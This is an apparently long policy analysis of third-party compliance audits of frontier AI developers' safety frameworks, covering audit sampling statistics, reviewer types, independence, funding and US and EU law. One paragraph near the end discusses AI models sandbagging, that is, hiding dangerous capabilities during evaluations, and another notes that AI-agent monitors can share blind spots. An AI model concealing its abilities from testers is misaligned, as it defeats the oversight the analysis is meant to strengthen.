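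The 44% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. It also doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true rate is lower, because the formula leaves out anything else the reviewer knows about the gate. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, gives an estimate of one in six for the chance of failure at the next release after four successes. That's much lower than 44%, but most people would still find it alarming in a control against catastrophe.

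### The past year and the next release

If the records are genuine, checking all four releases establishes whether the gate worked in 2027. The 44% limit applies to the process that produced those four results and will produce the next one.

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished enumerative questions from analytic ones. An enumerative question, such as how much a shipload of ore is worth, is about a particular set of things. An analytic question is about the process that produced them, and people ask it to decide what to do in future. Examining every item answers an enumerative question completely, within the limits of the method, but can't settle an analytic one. Deming (1941) had already pointed out that a manufacturer who tested everything made last month would still have only a sample of what the same machines would produce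 if they ran again under the same conditions.

A Type II opinion covers whether controls worked during the period examined, which is an enumerative question. Most readers want to know whether the controls will keep working, which is an analytic one. A payroll company's customers, for example, want to know whether their data will be safe next year. The sample of 25 account closures gives them some evidence about that, but readers of Larkfield's report have only four releases to judge from.

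Deming also argued that no statistical method can extend a result to untested conditions. An airline wrote to him that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service. He wondered how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet. After that, he required the engineers or other experts he worked with to state in advance the range of stress their tests would cover and to explain that the results held only within that range.

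### Releases under pressure

Much of the stress on a release gate is commercial. Suppose Larkfield's gate fails at 2% of ordinary releases but at 50% of releases that come just after a competitor has launched a better model. If all four releases in 2027 were ordinary, the gate had a 92% chance of no failures that year. If the next release comes just after such a launch, the chance of failure is 50%, which is above the 44% limit.

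The formula does not hold here because it assumes that every release is an independent trial with the same failure rate, and the outcomes of releases can share a cause. If one executive decides all year whether to respect the gate, the reviewer may learn little more from four successes than from one. In the extreme case, where the gate works at every release or fails at every release, the four count as a single trial and the limit rises to 90%.

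Because staff may behave better when they expect a review, a reviewed year is also a poor guide to an unreviewed one.

Dependence sometimes helps the developer. If software blocks the release of any model without a committee decision, one successful test provides a lot of evidence about later releases, as long as nobody changes the software or can override it.

For each release, a reviewer should therefore record the conditions as well as the result, such as whether the company had already announced a launch date and whether the test scores were close to a threshold. The order of the results matters too, since two failures in twelve releases would be more worrying if they were the last two. Deming pointed out that averages hide the order, and he recommended simple charts that preserve it.

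### When several controls must all work

Larkfield's gate is a chain of five controls: registering the model, testing it, sending the results to the committee, recording a decision and enforcing it. If each control works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all five work about 77% of the time (0.95^5). The chance that all five work at four releases in a row is about 36%. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each control would need to work about 99% of the time.

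For a chain like this, assuming independence makes little difference to the worst case. If five controls each fail 5% of the time, their failures can affect at most 25% of releases, so the chain works at least 75% of the time. At best, all the failures happen at the same releases, and the chain works 95% of the time.

Independence matters far more for controls that back each other up. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 5% of an AI agent's dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one action in 400. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because the developer built both on the same model, both could miss one in 20. A developer that multiplies the failure rates of its controls should have to show that they fail for different reasons.

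### Classifiers, gates and pauses

A misuse classifier, which screens requests for dangerous content, may operate millions of times a day, but very few of those requests are dangerous. Only the dangerous ones count as trials of whether it stops misuse. A reviewer who sampled 45 requests at random might find only harmless questions about cooking and homework, and would then learn nothing about whether the classifier stops people who want to make weapons.

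Reviewers can supply test requests themselves. If a classifier blocked all of about 2,300 dangerous test requests, the formula would put its failure rate on requests of that kind below 0.1%. But real attackers look for attacks the reviewers didn't think of, so the classifier could do much worse against them.

A single fault can also affect one part of the service for months, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. If a gap covered 1% of a company's traffic, a random sample of 45 requests would miss it 64% of the time. It would be better to send test requests through every product and every type of customer account.

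A release gate has a similar problem. Suppose all four of Larkfield's major models were well below every threshold, and the committee approved them all. The reviewer can confirm that the committee saw valid results and made a decision in all four cases. But the gate exists to stop dangerous models, and none of these cases tested whether the committee would refuse a launch.

A company may never have to act on a promise to pause development. If it never does, its record is equally consistent with any failure rate from zero to 100%. A SOC 2 auditor would list such a control without concluding whether it operated effectively. OpenAI's partial halt over its Astra model in August 2026 gave outsiders one case to study. Even if OpenAI did everything it had promised, one success would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 90%.

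The reviewer can still test the step that is supposed to trigger the pause. Larkfield has to compare test results with its thresholds whenever it evaluates a model, which may happen dozens of times a year. If staff do this carefully, readers have some reason to think the company would notice when its promise to pause applied, but they still wouldn't know whether it would keep that promise.

### Ways to get more evidence

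Larkfield could hold drills. To test a pause, the reviewer might give the evaluation team a fabricated result showing that a model has crossed a threshold, then check whether the result reaches the committee the same day, whether anyone on duty has the authority to stop a training run, and whether the engineers know how to stop it without losing their work. Twelve successful monthly drills would lower the limit for these practical steps to 17%, if the drills were independent and realistic.

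But a drill can't reproduce the losses a real pause would cause. Staff might handle a fabricated result perfectly because they know the launch will go ahead anyway. Unannounced drills help with junior staff, but somebody senior has to approve them and so knows they are drills, and senior executives are the people most likely to overrule a real pause. Larkfield could make the exercise more realistic by stopping a large training run for a few hours. The report should count drills separately from real events so readers don't mistake twelve drills for real pauses.

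Near-miss records would provide more cases. For example, a team might almost release a model without the required release decision, until an engineer notices an hour before the launch. The release would count as a success, but the near miss shows that an earlier step failed. A developer might record dozens of these in a year with only four major releases. However, the number depends on how willing people are to report them. If readers treat a long list as a bad sign, staff will write a shorter one. It therefore makes more sense to judge a company by how it investigates near misses than by how many it records.

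Longer periods help only a little. At four major releases a year, Larkfield would need more than eleven years without a failure to lower the limit to 5%. Lowering it to 1% would take 230 releases without a failure, or 57 years. Long before then, the company would have replaced the committee, the tests and the framework, so the early results would come from a different gate.

Pooling results across developers provides evidence faster. If twelve developers each had four major releases in a year and no gate failed, the upper limit on the average failure rate would be about 5%. But one developer's gate could be much worse than the average. If eleven gates were perfect and the twelfth failed half the time, the average failure rate would still be only about 4%. GAO tells auditors that they may be able to treat an agency's offices as one population if the controls at each office belong to one overall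 system. Auditors should consider how uniform the controls are, whether local staff can change them, and how much central oversight there is. Competing developers with different frameworks would not meet that condition. Pooled figures could still be useful to a regulator who wants to know how well release gates work across the industry.

The same caution applies inside one company. In Larkfield's mock report, the gate failed once in 46 cases, which gives an upper limit of about 8% on its failure rate. But those cases were 40 customer models and six agents for staff, and the failure was among the six. For those agents alone, the limit is 51%. Version 2 of the framework didn't apply the gate to such agents, so the reviewer shouldn't use the customer models as evidence about them.

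The best remedy is probably to study each case closely. With only four major releases, a reviewer can spend a week or two on each, reading the messages, interviewing the people who disagreed, and asking what the committee would have done if the scores had been worse. A release that the committee delayed or refused deserves the most attention, because it shows what happened when the gate went against the company's interests. This work relies on the reviewer's judgement and doesn't produce a percentage. Still, readers would learn more from one well-documented refusal, made while the company was racing a competitor, than from several routine approvals.

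### How much does one exception matter?

In an ordinary SOC 2 audit, a control can pass despite a few exceptions. Linford & Co gives the example of a company with 389 employees, all of whom should attend security training. The auditor samples 25 of them. If one missed the training, the auditor enlarges the sample to 40, and then to 60 after a second failure. The auditor concludes that the control isn't working only after a third failure.

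These extra chances make it easier for a bad control to pass. A control that failed 10% of the time would pass the first stage about 7% of the time and the full procedure about 12%. GAO is stricter and says that auditors who find too many failures should generally consult a sampling specialist before enlarging the sample, and shouldn't judge the larger sample by the usual tables. For controls over an agency's operations or its compliance with the law, one failure in a sample of 45 is enough to call the control ineffective.

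Even a long list of exceptions may not change the auditor's overall opinion. CBIZ's *SOC Benchmark Study*, an accounting firm's survey of reports for 2024, found that many reports with eight to ten exceptions still had no qualified opinion. This can be reasonable if other controls did the same job or if the failures did little harm, such as when an employee takes security training a week late.

A failure at a release gate is harder to recover from. The reviewer can't enlarge a sample that already includes every major release. Linford & Co treats even one failure in a monthly control as a failure of the whole control because the population is so small, and four releases are an even smaller population. The harm may also be irreversible. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back from people who have downloaded them.

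One failure in four releases shouldn't automatically lead to the worst conclusion, because exceptions range from a decision that the committee made on time but recorded a day late to a launch without any tests. Investigating the cause of a failure is especially important when there are too few cases to establish a rate. The reviewer should ask what would have happened if the model had been dangerous. Larkfield's unregistered coding agent turned out to be below every risk threshold, but nobody at the company knew that when staff began using it.

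## Who could carry out such a review, and what would make developers accept one?

An ordinary auditor could have found Larkfield's unregistered coding agent by comparing the company's register with its network logs. Judging whether Larkfield tested the agent properly in October would take someone who knows how to draw out a model's abilities. Hardly any organisation is good at both, so a joint team would probably have to do the review. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for such a review. Most of the pressure on them comes from governments, and Illinois is the only US state that will make frontier developers hire outside auditors.

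### Six kinds of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm as high, medium or low on several criteria. Three of these matter most here.

| Kind of firm | Examples | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation | METR, Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
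| Consulting | McKinsey, Accenture | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit | BABL AI, Holistic AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit | NCC Group, Mandiant | Low | Medium | High |
| Law | Latham & Watkins, Freshfields | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms know how to test a company's conduct, and they work for banks and defence clients that hold sensitive information. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500. But they know little about frontier models, and Homewood and colleagues aren't sure the firms would want the work, because the market is small and a mistake could hurt the firms' reputation.

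AI evaluation firms understand the models and already have working relationships with developers, but they are small, and none had done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues were writing in 2025. METR has since assessed Anthropic several times, but it was judging risk, not checking whether the company followed its own rules.

Security concerns weaken the case for AI audit firms as a compromise. These firms usually work for companies that use AI models, and such companies have less to protect than the ones that build the models. A developer that worries about foreign spies stealing its model weights would be reluctant to give an AI audit firm access.

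Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and in many places legal privilege would keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality might persuade a nervous developer to share its files, but it wouldn't help the public. Security auditors could check how a developer protects its weights, though Mandiant, for example, belongs to Google and could hardly review Google independently. Consulting firms have much the same strengths as the Big Four but lack their experience of compliance reviews.

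These ratings apply to whole categories, and a particular firm could rate higher than its category. An accounting firm that hired twenty experienced evaluators would no longer deserve a low rating for AI expertise.

### Joint teams

The most promising pair is an accounting firm and an evaluation firm. At Larkfield, the accountants could establish which models needed a committee decision and check when each decision was made. The evaluators could check whether the tests behind those decisions used strong enough methods. An accountant working alone might well have missed the weak methods in Anthropic's 2024 tests.

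Homewood and colleagues suggest that a Big Four firm could carry out a minimal review alone, work with an evaluation firm on a more ambitious one, and work with experts in particular fields on a comprehensive one.

The developer could hire each firm separately, hire a consortium, or hire a lead firm that subcontracts to the others. A lead firm makes the most sense for a Type II review because somebody has to sign the opinion. When several firms share responsibility, each can blame the others for a missed failure. But a lead firm could overrule evaluators who think the tests were too weak, so the report should include the evaluators' own conclusions.

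The law that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could meet that requirement with subcontractors. The lead auditor must sign the results, and the report must list everyone who worked on the audit.

### Keeping secrets

Homewood and colleagues expect a team that includes a Big Four firm to handle secrets well. That will be true only if the team divides access among its members, because a secret can leak through the least careful member.

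Letting in a reviewer is a risk for an AI developer, because the reviewer might learn about weak points in its security or about a coming release. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to get into data at the bank Capital One.

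Companies in other industries limit this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, giving each reviewer access only to what they need, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. In Illinois, a developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict them from taking notes and from copying or removing documents.

If a developer restricts notes and copies, the auditor may be unable to prove to an inspector later that the work was thorough. One solution would be to keep the working papers in a locked store on the developer's premises, which the developer could open only with the auditor present. An inspector could then read the papers two years later without the developer's secrets leaving the building.

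### Who pays?

The company being examined pays for a SOC 2 report, and under the Illinois law the developer also pays for its own audit. The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors are more tempted to be lenient when there are few large clients, as in frontier AI. Small auditors are also more tempted than large ones. A $1 million review would provide a tenth of the revenue of an evaluation firm with an income of $10 million, while a Big Four firm would barely notice losing that client. But auditors also have a reason to be strict, because companies tend to want auditors whom other people trust.

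A large firm is more likely to have a conflict of interest because of its other business. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting. The Illinois law has no explicit ban of that kind.

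Evaluation firms can have a subtler conflict of interest. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires competent outside testing, and a firm tests Larkfield's models before each release. If the same firm also did the compliance review, it would have to judge its own tests. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that doesn't sell the company other services, including evaluations. But there are so few good evaluation firms that a developer might struggle to find separate firms for testing and review.

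The same shortage makes it hard to restrict job moves, even though a reviewer who hopes to join the developer next year may not want to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. An earlier draft of AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A 12-month wait for just the people who lead a review would be a reasonable compromise, because they are few and have the most influence over the opinion.

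Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. A state could use a similar levy to pay for the audits and choose the auditors itself. The auditor would then have no reason to please the developer, though it might try to please the state.

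### Who would inspect the reviewers?

Readers of an audit can't easily tell whether the auditor did the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the audit regulator that Congress set up after Enron. This body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They hope a nonprofit could change its methods as fast as the industry changes.

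California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, in September 2026. Under AB 1405, the state must open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before conducting the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's independence rules.

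SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must publish criteria for this status by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending or removing it. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

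A complaints system has limited use for frontier audits because the developer's own staff are best placed to notice a superficial review, and the developer benefits from one. An inspector who picked a few finished audits each year and reread the evidence would be more likely to catch a superficial review. The first Illinois audits will also come a year before California's register has to open.

### Who would demand a report?

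SOC 2 spread because customers asked for it. A hospital that sends patient records to a contractor will suffer if the contractor loses them, and it can take its business elsewhere if the contractor refuses to provide a report. With catastrophic AI risks, most of the people who would be harmed have no contract with the developer, so they can't apply this kind of pressure.

Large customers have leverage over developers, but they tend to worry about things other than catastrophic risks. A bank wants to know whether a developer will protect its data and whether an AI agent will mishandle its accounts. A safety report might help with the agent. But the bank gains almost nothing by asking whether the developer tests its models for biological weapons risks, because if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the bank would suffer whichever supplier it had chosen.

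Insurers look more promising because they lose money when things go wrong. But an insurer pays no more than its policy limit. Illinois defines a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. An insurer with a $500 million policy would lose the same amount whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would concentrate on preventing smaller and more frequent losses. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require developers that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Without such a requirement, many insurers may exclude the risk and never ask for a report.

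Investors can demand a lot of information before they invest, and a scandal could make their shares worthless. But they also profit when a developer beats its rivals to a release, and they can't lose more than they put in.

Rival developers are an unusual source of demand for these reviews. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta both define acceptable risk partly by what competitors do. A trustworthy report that a competitor was keeping its promises would remove one excuse for cutting corners. Reviews work best if all the leading developers accept them together, since none wants to be the only one publishing its failures.

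Governments are closest to the hospital's position because they buy AI models and also answer to the people who would be harmed. Brundage and colleagues want public purchasing rules to require audits, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. A government could do this without passing a safety law, and a developer that refused an audit would lose the contract. The White House has so far relied on persuasion, as in its December 2026 agreement with six companies.

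Lawsuits may eventually create some demand too. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the model's having passed an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer's lawyers might therefore recommend a review that no customer had requested. They might also worry about what it would find, because a company that learned of a danger and did nothing would be harder to defend in court.

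### Restricted or public?

A SOC 2 report suits customers who can read it under a confidentiality agreement and ask questions about it. The public can't do either. A SOC 3 report is meant for everyone, but it leaves out the auditor's detailed tests and results. If the payroll company published a SOC 3 report for 2025, readers would see a favourable opinion but not the missed September review.

Neither format suits a risk to the public. SOC 2 reports were restricted because outsiders might misunderstand them, but that reason is less persuasive when the outsiders bear the risk. However, a full safety report could contain instructions for bypassing a classifier. It makes sense to publish the scope, the opinion and every exception, and to restrict only the details that would help an attacker.

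Homewood and colleagues are more cautious. Even in their comprehensive version, the public would get a summary, and only selected outsiders would see the detailed results. They also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. This is a good idea because employees can check the report against what they see at work. An engineer who read that the committee had reviewed every internal agent would know if a nearby team was using one that it had not reviewed.

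Illinois goes further than SOC 3 by requiring developers to publish the report itself, with redactions. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so a regulator who later became suspicious could go to court to obtain the redacted parts.

### The law in December 2026

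Most of the laws on safety frameworks require developers to publish a document and do what it says, without anyone outside checking.

| Measure | Status | What developers must do | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | None by outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | None by outsiders |
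| Illinois Act | Frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year | Outside audit; could cover a date or a period |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Give the regulator a framework and assess it yearly | Self-assessment covering the time since the last one |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing | Rules for auditors only |
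| "Great American AI Act" | Discussion draft | Hire a federally licensed auditor | Outside audit, if enacted |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, 2025). Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the law, but the framework requirement and these fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state must also find out about a violation before it can impose a fine, and without an auditor it depends mainly on incident reports, whistleblowers and whatever the developer publishes.

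California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047 would have required them annually, but the governor vetoed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In 2025, SB 53 also contained an audit requirement, which would have started only in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers then removed the requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a later analysis by the same committee.

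New York followed a similar path. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. An early draft required outside auditors, but the final version does not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with language like California's.

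The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines for violations after the first can reach $3 million. The Act sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to carry it out, but the disclosure statement that developers must file with that office contains mostly names, addresses and owners, so it provides no evidence about whether they follow their frameworks.

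Illinois is the exception. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. A Type II report differs from a written policy in the same way, but the law doesn't require auditors to test a whole period. Developers have until January 2028 to prepare for their first audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They could use the time to start keeping the records that a year-long test would need.

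The fines in Illinois give developers a reason to choose a cheap audit. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is about the minimum cost of a thorough audit. A developer that hires someone to read its policies for a few weeks could spend less and might satisfy the law. An honest list of violations could also prompt fines of up to $3 million each. The state could improve the incentives by issuing guidance that audits must cover the whole year, and by being more lenient about failures that a developer finds and repairs itself.

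Leaving California, New York and Illinois to avoid the rules would be expensive for developers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

A federal law could change all of this, but Congress hasn't passed one. DLA Piper (2026) describes the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress. It would have large developers hire independent verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government. Licensing would address the quality of auditors, but a licensed firm's audit could still cover only a single day. Virginia has asked its officials to study whether a similar system would be feasible there.

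The Illinois law lets developers follow an approved federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits that are at least roughly as strict. A weaker federal law would therefore not replace the Illinois audits unless Congress also overrode the state law.

In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Homewood and colleagues used its third draft, which recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. The final version, from July 2025, also covers past adherence. At least once a year, a signatory must assess its framework and record any instances in which it didn't follow it since the last assessment, with the reasons, and the regulator receives the result.

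This is the only measure in the table that explicitly calls for an account of conduct over a period, but the company writes that account itself. In SOC 2 terms, the account is management's assertion without an auditor. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test models in many cases, but those tests help show what a model can do at one time, not whether the company followed its own rules.

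### The European precedent for annual audits

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit each year. Homewood and colleagues mention that Big Four firms do some of these audits. Auditing a platform resembles reviewing a safety framework, because each platform identifies its own risks and chooses its own remedies.

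The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. The auditor also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report, with redactions if necessary, within three months of receiving it.

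The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered roughly the first year of the rules. They showed that accountants and other auditors can test a large technology company's compliance over a period and publish the results, including failures.

The platform audits also had weaknesses that would probably recur with AI. Auditors can easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but it is much harder to establish whether its measures against disinformation are "reasonable". The platforms gave auditors the benchmarks from their own compliance monitoring, and with no settled public standard, auditors had little else to judge by. An auditor would face the same problem with OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

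Enforcement has depended more on the regulator than on the auditors. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X. It had opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so platforms have a much stronger reason to take a bad audit seriously than developers in Illinois will have.

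Some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers lost the auditor's view on the most disputed parts of a platform's conduct. Illinois could avoid this by requiring auditors to report at least the facts they found, even when the Attorney General is investigating the same events.

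## What would a clean Type II report leave unproved?

Suppose Larkfield repairs its register and gets a clean report for 2028, with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. Readers could reasonably conclude that the company followed its safety framework that year. They wouldn't know whether this made its models safe enough, because the framework's requirements might be too weak or its tests might miss the danger. They would also have to trust that the reviewer did the work properly and that Larkfield's executives didn't deceive the reviewer.

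### Weak promises, faithfully kept

The most serious problem is that Larkfield, like the companies that buy SOC 2 reports, largely set its own standard. One payroll company might promise to restore service within four hours of a failure and another within five days, and both could get a clean report for keeping their promises. This does little harm in the payroll market, because customers can compare the promises and pay more for the faster company, but the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm can't switch to a stricter developer.

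Reviews could even reward weak frameworks. If Larkfield promises to test its main model every month and misses one month in a year, its report will contain an exception even though it ran eleven tests. A rival that promised one test and ran it would get a clean report. After a year or two of such comparisons, Larkfield's lawyers might well advise it to promise less.

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had revised their frameworks to be less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. A Type II report would list the changes made during the year, but the reviewer wouldn't have to say whether they were wise.

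Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could also fall across the industry, because several developers measure acceptable risk against what their competitors have released. For example, if each developer promised to add no more than 5% to the risk from models already on the market, fifteen releases could double that risk even if every developer kept its promise.

One remedy is to read the report alongside a rating of the framework. A clean report and a low rating from SaferAI would together mean that the developer had reliably kept a weak or incomplete set of promises, which readers couldn't learn from either document alone.

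The reviewer could also use outside standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as the companies' own policies. They also want auditors to choose their own measures where necessary, rather than only confirm results on measures the company chose. Little best practice is settled yet, but a reviewer could at least list every commitment that a competitor has made and Larkfield hasn't, without having to decide how much risk society should accept.

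It would also help if Larkfield had to state its risk tolerance in numbers. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to challenge. If Larkfield wrote that it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, outsiders would notice a change to 1 in 1,000 in the next version.

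These additions would make a weak framework easier to spot, but they are themselves parts of an adequacy review. This objection still applies to a test of compliance alone.

### The right process and the wrong answer

A demanding framework can still fail if its tests don't work. When the payroll company closes a former employee's account, everyone understands the effect, and an auditor can confirm it by trying to log in. But whether an evaluation detects a dangerous capability is an open scientific question.

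Larkfield's framework might require extra safeguards for a model that can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. To test for this ability, the evaluation team asks each new model 200 questions about laboratory work. A score of 60% or more means the model may have reached the threshold.

In March 2028 a new model scores 38%. The team fixed the questions and the 60% limit in advance, tested the exact version that Larkfield planned to release, and used the strongest settings it knew. The safety committee received the results on time, discussed them for two hours and approved the release. The reviewer later checks the dates, reads the minutes and matches the model's fingerprint, then reruns the test, gets 39% and finds no exceptions to report.

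But the questions mostly tested whether the model could recall facts. Novices can look up facts, but they usually get stuck when an experiment fails and they don't know why. The model is excellent at diagnosing failed experiments from a photograph and a short description. It was already past the danger point when the committee approved it, even though every control had operated as described.

| | Payroll company's account closures | Larkfield's biology evaluation |
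|---|---|---|
| What staff did | Closed each account on the employee's last day | Ran the agreed test on the right model before release |
| What the reviewer checked | Closure records and the live system | Logs, fingerprint, minutes and a rerun |
| Exceptions | None | None |
| What the control achieved | Former employees can't log in | The committee approved a dangerous model |
| How anyone would find a flaw in the design | Try to log in | Better research, or someone misuses the model |

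The rerun didn't help because it repeated the same mistake. A hundred reruns would have given a very precise average close to 38%, but it would still have answered the wrong question. Brundage and colleagues say auditors need to protect two properties of a test that a rerun can't establish: construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, meaning that the result carries over to the conditions in which people really use the model.

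AI models might also behave differently when people test them. Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, but they don't estimate how often this happens. If it happened at Larkfield, the reviewer's rerun would probably produce the same false result as the company's test, because whatever led the model to hide its abilities the first time would still apply. Accountants are used to employees who behave better during an audit, but they have never had to worry that the systems they check, such as user accounts, would do the same.

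Improving the tests can reduce risk more than improving compliance. Suppose Larkfield's release gate operates for 95% of dangerous models, its tests detect 70% of the dangerous models they are run on, and the committee blocks every model that the tests flag. The gate then stops about 67% of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.70). Perfect compliance would raise this to only 70%, while a 90% detection rate would raise it to about 86% with compliance still at 95%. For the payroll company, the detection rate is close to 100%, so almost all the remaining risk comes from people not following the procedure. Nobody knows the true detection rate for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so nobody can say how much of the risk a Type II review would address.

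Other industries learned partly from accidents which controls work. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

The reviewer shouldn't give a favourable opinion on design just because the test looks professional. METR showed the kind of judgement needed when it doubted whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer could also ask for evidence about the test itself. For example, Larkfield might train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then see whether an evaluation team that didn't know about the ability could find it. Failure would show that the team's methods were too weak, but success would show less, because an ability that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

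If there is too little evidence to judge a test's design, the reviewer can disclaim an opinion on the design and report only whether staff ran the test. That report would be more accurate, though no longer clean. Reviewers could still give ordinary opinions on controls whose effects are well understood, such as requiring a second person to approve access to a model's weights.

### Quality failures in the SOC 2 market

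SOC 2 reports themselves can be poor. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, describes the concerns of members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect a company's evidence automatically, which can save a lot of work, but some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and so can't sign the reports. Some refer their clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that can.

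Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of some reports that you could compare any five and find them identical except for the client's logo. The article also warned that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, taking the client's word on matters that need testing. The accountants who raised these concerns work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial interest in raising them. However, the AICPA's subsequent response suggests the concerns were justified.

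A much more serious accusation followed in March. Delve, a start-up founded by two former MIT students in 2023, sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar examinations. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous former client, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without doing the work. DeepDelver also said that during the sales process Delve cut its price for a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included.

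The main evidence was a leaked set of 494 draft and completed SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports in the set contained the same tests and conclusions. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its system.

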